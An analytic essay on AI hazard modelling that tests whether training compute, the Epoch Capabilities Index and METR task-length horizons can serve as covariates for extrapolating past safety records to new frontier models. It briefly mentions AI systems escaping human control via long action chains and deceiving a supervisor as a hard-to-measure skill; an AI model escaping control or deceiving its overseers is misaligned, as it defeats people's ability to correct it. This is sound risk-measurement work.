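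If someone does test for self-copying, every past system scores 0 and the new one scores 1. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so the new system now fails the hull test. Its leverage can't be calculated, because a column of zeros makes X′X impossible to invert. Those zeros also mean that the record contains no information about how self-copying affects the hazard.

A ceiling on scores can also make the checks miss a difference. If past systems have scored 98 and 100, a new score of 99 is inside the range whatever the system's true ability. King and Zeng say their checks are "conditional on the choice of explanatory variables and their valid measurement", and they treat omitted-variable bias as a separate problem from extrapolation bias. Failing a check therefore shows that the new system differs from past ones in the measured respects, but passing does not show whether it differs in other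 respects.

### When an ordinary system looks unprecedented

The opposite error is to treat a system as new when past experience does apply to it. Suppose a developer trains a system with ten times the usual compute, and it still has z = 5. The 600 clean system-years are good evidence about it, and the bound of 0.005 holds. A modeller who uses training compute as the covariate would find no exposure at the new value and discard the record. The modeller would then need another 600 clean system-years from the new system to recover the same bound. If the modeller instead extrapolates and assumes the extra compute adds three units to z, the bound is 0.135, which is 27 times too high.

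Release date is an extreme case because every new system has a later date than every old one. A modeller who required overlap in release date could never apply any past record to a new system.

Adding more measures makes this error more likely. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analysed the trade-off for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Adjusting for more facts makes it less likely that an important difference stays hidden, but it also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, until some treated people have no untreated counterpart. If every kind of person has at least a 10 percent chance of being in either group, no method can predict people's groups from the measured facts with more than 90 percent accuracy. Engineers can usually distinguish a new AI system from its predecessors with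 certainty once they record enough details, many of which are irrelevant to the hazard.

New data are less likely to fall inside the convex hull of earlier data when more measurements are used to describe them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) described images by the numbers that a trained neural network computes from them, then checked how many test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With ten of these numbers, 90 percent did, but the share fell to 26 percent with twenty and 1 percent with thirty. Because image-recognition systems work well anyway, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that lying outside the hull is not a sign that predictions will fail.

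In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the result depends on how one describes the images. When he compressed the activity of a network's last layer to the few dimensions it uses, he found most test images inside the hull. He too doubted that hull membership was the relevant criterion. His finding offers hazard modellers limited reassurance, because standard test images resemble the training images by design, whereas developers build new AI systems to be different from old ones.

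Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides made a similar complaint about King and Zeng's test. They called it too severe, partly because more cases fall outside the hull as variables are added. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) conceded that the test may be too conservative for a researcher who already knows the right model, but argued that researchers almost never do. They said more cases fall outside the hull because the data really do become sparser with each added variable. Dividing each of ten variables into ten bands creates ten billion combinations, which no realistic data set fills. They also said that researchers must decide which variables belong in the model before running the test. They had already warned in their 2006 article that adding squares or products of variables that don't belong can make a case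 look like an extrapolation when it isn't one.

If a single measure met Prentice's condition, an AI hazard model would need few capability variables, because past and new systems would have to overlap only on that measure. But the modeller with 600 clean years wrongly assumed that the test score met the condition.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If a modeller wrongly discards a record, they have no bound to report, which gives others an opening to argue that the unfamiliar measure doesn't matter and the old evidence still applies. A modeller who wrongly keeps the record reports 0.005, and nothing in the data gives anyone a reason to check it. But if modellers discard records so freely that every release counts as unprecedented, the label no longer helps anyone identify the systems that are.

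## Does training compute track the hazard?

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A modeller who uses it as the covariate may discard a safety record because a new training run was unusually large. The modeller could just as easily make the opposite error and treat a stronger system as familiar, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 illustrate.

### Counting the operations

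For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which accounts for the other 4. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

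Developers of closed models seldom publish N or D, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion a second. To estimate the total for a whole run, outsiders multiply one chip's weekly peak by the number of chips, the number of weeks and the share of peak speed the chips achieved.

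Each of these inputs can be uncertain. For one large OpenAI run, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the duration at 90 to 165 days. The two low figures give 3.6 million chip-days and the two high figures give 16.5 million, about 4.6 times as many. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had even less information about Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and inferred the model's compute from its benchmark scores. Using that figure to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

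### A first filter for regulators

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model poses no such risk. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

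Heim and Koessler's case for these thresholds is largely practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so precautions can begin before the model exists. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without removing the ability, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model weaker. A high threshold also applies only to rich companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

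Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks risk because more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. They accept that all three steps are imperfect, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Together, these imperfections weaken the link considerably. If each step were a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

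*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and capability is changing too fast for a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent. Hooker credits better data and better methods, many of which add little or nothing to training compute. She also gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B.

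Comparing parameters exaggerates the gap in compute, though. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. The better model therefore had 1/22 of the parameters but about 1/5 of the compute, so compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order by a wide margin.

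Hooker also objects that two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. This objection matters less for a hazard model because safety training mainly affects propensity, which has its own term in the hazard model.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter similarly argue in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that different uses of compute add different amounts of capability, that some uses are never counted, and that a deployed system's abilities also depend on its tools. They still think compute can help regulators choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler also support using compute, but only as an "initial filter", and would use capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker would give compute a smaller role, as one ingredient of a risk index, and would examine the top 5 to 10 percent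 of models on that index so that the threshold moves as models improve.

A filter can be less accurate than a covariate. It only has to place the models that need closer review above a threshold, and the review can clear any that were flagged unnecessarily, although the amount of review grows as more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A covariate has to put every model in the right order and at the right distance from the others, because the hazard estimate follows directly from its value. In the 2025 backtest, compute predicted benchmark results less accurately than a combination of other benchmark scores did.

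### A stronger model from a smaller run

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was likely the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for either model in that analysis, but its other estimates suggest a rough figure for GPT-4.5. It expected GPT-4.5's training to have cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, which it estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, GPT-4.5 would have used somewhat less compute than Grok 4. For GPT-5, Epoch AI says only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more, so there is better evidence for which model used more compute than for how much more it used.

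Benchmarks rank these models differently than training compute does. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was roughly a year ahead. The paper also fits a curve relating its scores to the length of tasks models can finish, and on that curve GPT-5's tasks would be about eight times as long as GPT-4.5's (e^(3.69 × 0.56)). Grok 4 had a larger training run than GPT-5 but scores lower, at 2.51. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

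The reversal happened because developers changed how they allocate training compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason through problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

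OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the computing power for experiments, with competitors such as Anthropic already ahead in coding. So OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

An earlier pair of models shows that such a gain can take little extra compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with additional training that Epoch AI puts at less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. If a hazard model triples the hazard for every tenfold increase in training compute, 10 percent more compute raises the hazard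 by less than 5 percent.

The same hazard model puts the hazards of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order. If GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the hazard model would assign it 0.72 times GPT-4.5's hazard. Pooling records by rank would not help, because a modeller who ranks by compute would treat GPT-4.5 as more capable and apply its clean record to GPT-5 in full.

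Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total. They also doubted that post-training could lift a model past rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. This advice was reasonable in mid-2024 but soon became outdated. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after two tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in post-training to slow and total compute to rise again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. Even if it did, a modeller could not simply fit one curve to models from before and after the shift toward post-training, because the same number of operations would produce different amounts of capability.

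### What the final run leaves out

Counting only the compute used in a model's final training run leaves out the experiments that made the run possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A final run costing just under $500 million would be less than a tenth of the 2024 total. When an experiment leads to a better training method, the model becomes more capable without any increase in its counted compute.

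Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", causes a different problem. In Epoch AI's example, the student DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If the hazard triples with each tenfold increase in training compute, counting only the student's run gives it less than a fifth of the teacher's hazard, which is too low for a model that performs nearly as well. Adding the teacher's run brings the student's total to 103 percent of the teacher's compute, so the student is wrongly assigned a slightly higher hazard than the teacher even though it is the weaker model.

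Developers also use models to write training data, which took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU AI Act counts this compute but the US order did not, so one model could have had two official totals. Neither includes compute for reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

Training compute also leaves out the computing time spent when someone uses the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of this time could make a model below a legal threshold as capable as models above it, although a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its usual computing time without further research. Adding this time to the training total would not solve the problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier writes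 a million tokens while working on one task, it uses 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or about one 45-millionth of its training compute. Those tokens could change what the system achieves on the task but would barely change the total. A hazard model needs computing time per task as a separate covariate, whose value depends on the user as well as the AI model.

### Effective compute as a repair

Effective compute multiplies training compute by an estimate of how much more efficient training methods have become since a reference date. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a model trained t years after that date has

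effective compute = C × g^t

Estimating g requires a measure of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its own capability score, a, in the equation

a = k · ln C + b

where k is the benefit of more compute with methods held fixed, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

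That 6 is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 family gives an annual gain of about 4 times and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Each family contains only four models. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but there was too little data to test this.

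Other published estimates start at about 3 times a year and reach 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, in which developers match an ability that an earlier model already had. The table applies several of these rates to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date. Suppose that past exposure extends to 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP and the hazard triples with every tenfold increase.

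| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute (FLOP) | Hazard relative to no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 14 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 42 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.8 × 10^29 | 50 |

If g is 3 per year, the model falls just inside the observed range, but if g is 6, it lies a factor of 3.6 above the top. Both values are well within the published estimates, so the modeller's choice of g determines whether the model counts as familiar. The gap between the two results also grows with time, from a factor of 4 after two years to a factor of 8 after three.

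Even the right value of g would be an average. The logarithm of effective compute is ln C + t · ln g, a fixed weighted sum of log compute and the date, so two models trained at the same time with the same compute get the same value even if their post-training is very different.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out a little over five months apart. At a rate of 6 times a year, methods improve by a factor of about 2.2 in that time. If GPT-5 used half the compute, its effective compute would be only 1.1 times that of GPT-4.5, but their capability scores imply a ratio of e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28. The ratio is about 16 with the k from the Llama 2 family and over 100 with the k from Llama 3.1. Adjusting compute for better methods would then put GPT-5 slightly ahead but miss most of the gap. In the tripling model, a ratio of 1.1 makes GPT-5's hazard about 5 percent higher than GPT-4.5's, while a ratio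 of 28 makes it nearly five times as high.

If a modeller instead works out each model's efficiency from its own score, the result is the capability score in other units, because the equation rearranges to ln C + b/k = a/k. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it. They think it is useful inside companies, which have the necessary data, but advised regulators against using it for now.

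### Missing figures for 2026

Every version of the measure requires knowing C. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, although it estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either the trend had slowed or developers had stopped revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs.

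Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five large developers devote to research, training and running models. These are company totals, so they don't show how much went into any particular model. The only public estimates for individual closed frontier models of 2026 seem to be informal guesses, some of them above 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders therefore cannot check Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6.

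A regulator could require developers to disclose training compute figures. These would be most useful for comparing models trained with the same recipe, as in the Llama families, where more compute predicts a higher score. The regulator would still have to measure the capabilities of a model trained with a new recipe.

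## Do benchmark scores and combined indices track the hazard?

A benchmark tests what a finished model can do, however it was built. It has a fixed set of tasks and a grading rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. The tasks cover only a sample of what the model might do, and they favour work that is easy to grade, such as mathematics, coding and exam questions. Using the score as a covariate therefore assumes that the skills it measures are related to those that create the hazard. Even if they are related, the score distinguishes between systems only within a limited range of ability.

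### The band a single test covers

Data that Epoch AI published in 2025 on three mathematics benchmarks show how narrow the band can be. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath goes up to research level. The second column gives each model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A dash means the data contain no score.

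| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the first three models well but leaves little room above GPT-4. FrontierMath is so hard that it can't separate weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was much better.

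When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems. In September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43, or 97.6 percent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems.

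The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. As the score rises towards the maximum, each additional right answer adds more to the log-odds. On a 43-problem benchmark, going from 21 right to 22 adds 0.09, while going from 41 to 42 adds 0.72 and brings the log-odds to ln 42, or about 3.7. A perfect score gives no finite estimate because there are no wrong answers to divide by.

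A perfect score on the 43 problems still sets a lower limit on the true log-odds of a correct answer. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the zero-failure bound applies, with wrong answers in place of catastrophes. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is at most 6.7 percent, so the log-odds are at least 2.6.

### How ECI joins tests together

ECI avoids the ceiling of any one test by placing many tests on a common scale. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI uses the formula for test success introduced earlier, but for a whole benchmark instead of a single task:

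score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, the counterpart of the sharpness a in the earlier version. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

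A steep benchmark is therefore precise for only a short time. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, the best models cross ARC-AGI's 13-point range in about eleven months and WeirdML's 35-point range in two and a half years.

Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common in the table above, but GPT-4 took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and o1-mini took both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Their scores show how much harder each test is than the one before. GPT-4's scores alone would be weak evidence, because 92 percent and 1 percent are both on the flat ends of their curves. The index relies on many such overlaps, and the fitting procedure estimates the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once.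 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The choice of scale doesn't matter in a hazard model, because doubling the number of points between models halves β.

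### From two scores to a difference in capability

Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a score p implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose one model scores 70 percent on ARC-AGI and another scores 70 percent on WeirdML. Both scores have log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Dividing by 0.21 for ARC-AGI puts the first model 4.0 points above the difficulty of 145.4, at 149.4. Dividing by 0.08 for WeirdML puts the second model 10.6 points above it, at 156.0. The same percentage on two equally difficult tests therefore implies capabilities 6.6 points apart, or nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

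Real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI gives each benchmark a noise level, s, and assumes that the standard deviation of a score is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. If s is 0.1 on ARC-AGI, the standard deviation at an expected score of 50 percent is 10 percentage points, which corresponds to about 1.9 ECI points. At 95 percent, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 percentage points, but the curve is so flat there that this corresponds to about 4.4 ECI points, making the capability estimate more than twice as uncertain.

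The index's method changed in late 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. The new method fits a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI reports each model's mean capability and a 90 percent credible interval, which has a 90 percent probability of containing the model's capability if the statistical model is right. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.

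The Bayesian method still can't use a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9 percent. On ARC-AGI alone, 99.9 percent would imply an ECI of 178, while 99 percent would imply 167. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice of replacement still affects the published index. The problem will grow as the best models get perfect scores on more tests.

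### The frontier in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its ECI of 174 beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The last column of the table shows the hazard relative to GPT-5, assuming, only for illustration, that the hazard doubles with every five ECI points.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Hazard relative to GPT-5 |
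|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 0.04 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 28 |

If the hazard doubled every ten ECI points, Claude Fable 5.2 would have about 5 times GPT-5's hazard instead of 28. Whichever slope the modeller chooses, the score correctly places the new model outside the range of past public use, because no publicly released system had reached an ECI of 174 before November 9.

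Smaller differences are less informative. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72 percent probability for Claude Opus 5.5. A modeller who combined records by rank and applied Astra's clean record to Opus 5.5 would have about a 28 percent chance of having the two in the wrong order.

### ECI as a covariate

Unlike training compute, ECI ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, by more than 12 points. It covers well over 150 models, from an early open model with a score of 54 to current frontier models, so a modeller can assign a value to most of the systems people have used.

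Some evidence suggests that the combined score captures more than the individual tests it is made from. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the combined capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median one accounted for 62 percent. FrontierMath accounted for 97 percent, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

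The S-shaped curve that sets the distances between scores also affects the hazard estimate. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 percent on one benchmark. The second step is 1.6 times as long as the first on the S-shaped curve, while the two are equal on a straight line. If the hazard grows exponentially with distance and triples over the first step, it rises 17-fold over both steps on the curve and ninefold on the line.

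With dozens of overlapping benchmarks, most models are on the steep part of some curve, so using another reasonable curve would probably not change the broad order of models or the upward trend. Scores at the top of the scale are less robust because few models do well on the newest tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for these tests are uncertain and probably too high, so a model that does well on one may get too high a capability score. New systems are at the top of the scale, and their hazard estimates depend on how far they score above older ones.

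Test designers also build new benchmarks from problems that today's best models fail, and these problems may be hard for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as an unusual format. When the next generation of models learns to solve them, its ECI and estimated hazard rise, even if nothing relevant to a catastrophe has changed. Scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model would guard against this. But older benchmarks are the most likely to have reached their ceiling, which is the problem ECI was meant to solve.

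Developers can also optimise their models for the tests, which can inflate the scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. An inflated score makes a system's safety record look as if it came from a stronger system. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7. Suppose, for illustration, that Kimi K3's true level were five points lower and that it had run for a thousand system-years without an incident. Because the two scores are nearly equal, a modeller would apply Kimi K3's upper bound of 0.003 a year to Opus 4.8. If the hazard doubles every five points, the bound for Opus 4.8 should be about 0.006, twice as high.

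### One number for many skills

A general score can rank two systems in the wrong order on the skill that matters for a particular harm. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks an earlier edition of the index down by field:

| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

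If the hazard depended on software engineering and doubled every five points, Astra's hazard would be about two thirds of Fable 5.1's. A modeller who used the general index would instead estimate Astra's hazard to be about a third higher than Fable 5.1's.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. The cybersecurity index adds many tests that the general one leaves out, so it can detect hacking ability that doesn't show up in any of the scores behind a model's general ECI.

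The argument for using a single number is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that one capability value per model accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. It also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two statistical components explained most of the variation between models. The larger one was close to ECI. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", after the tendency of Anthropic's Claude models to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. On the 2026 leaderboard, Zhu found that a plain average of other benchmarks predicted performance on professional-style tasks fairly well, which also supports using a single number.

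These correlations justify using a general index when nothing better is available, but models with the same score can differ more than the percentages suggest. If ECI accounts for 81 percent of the variance in some dangerous skill, the standard deviation of the unexplained part is √0.19, or 44 percent of the original. Two models with the same ECI would then typically differ in that skill by about 0.6 of the standard deviation across all models. If the hazard rises tenfold with each standard deviation of the skill, their hazards would differ by a factor of about 4.

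The correlation also arises partly because most companies build models to be good at many things, and newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. A model trained mainly on hacking or virology would break the pattern, and a modeller relying on ECI would have no warning of it. The correlation has also been tested only on skills that benchmarks sample. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its own set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the high figures are weaker evidence about skills such as deceiving a supervisor.

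### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them, while the best AI system scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a harness that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

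The difference in log-odds is 6.4. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, which is only an assumption, this would correspond to about 30 ECI points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is sensitive to small score changes near the ceiling, and a score of 99 percent instead of 99.9 would reduce it to 19 points. But even 19 points is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of frontier models, and the gap comes entirely from the software around one model.

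The foundation is right to treat the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. But a hazard model needs the score for the harness in which the system actually runs, and a new score whenever a company changes that harness.

ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but takes other results from outside sources, where different models have often been tested with different harnesses. Part of the gap between two models' ECI scores may therefore come from differences in harness.

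Safeguards can alter a score too. Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts, and testers can have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would use it, including refusals and substitutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis took the second approach and recorded Opus 4.8 answering about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. The blended score is a reasonable covariate for the hazard of the product in normal use, but not for the hazard of a stolen copy running without safeguards. It is likely to understate Fable 5's ability most in science, where tests would detect knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

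## Does the length of tasks a system can finish track the hazard?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work. The time horizon also reflects how well a system handles long chains of actions, which it would probably need to do to escape human control. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure it up to the length of its longest tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by mid-2026.

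### From human hours to a horizon

METR's suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

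METR then puts the model in a harness, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the system six times on each test task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look at suspicious runs. The last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve in an equivalent form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^m)

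Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and m is the steepness of the curve. (Zhao writes β for m, but β already stands for the slope of the catastrophe hazard.) When t equals h, the chance is one half for any m. With a horizon of two hours and m = 1, the predicted success rate is 89 percent on a 15-minute task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, not by how long an AI system works on it. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would often need less time.

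### What the hours include and leave out

A modeller can estimate how many hours of skilled work a harmful project would take and compare that estimate with a system's horizon, which isn't possible with an ECI of 160. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, which is another reason to look at length. The scale also covers a long history of models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), collects horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or more than ten doublings.

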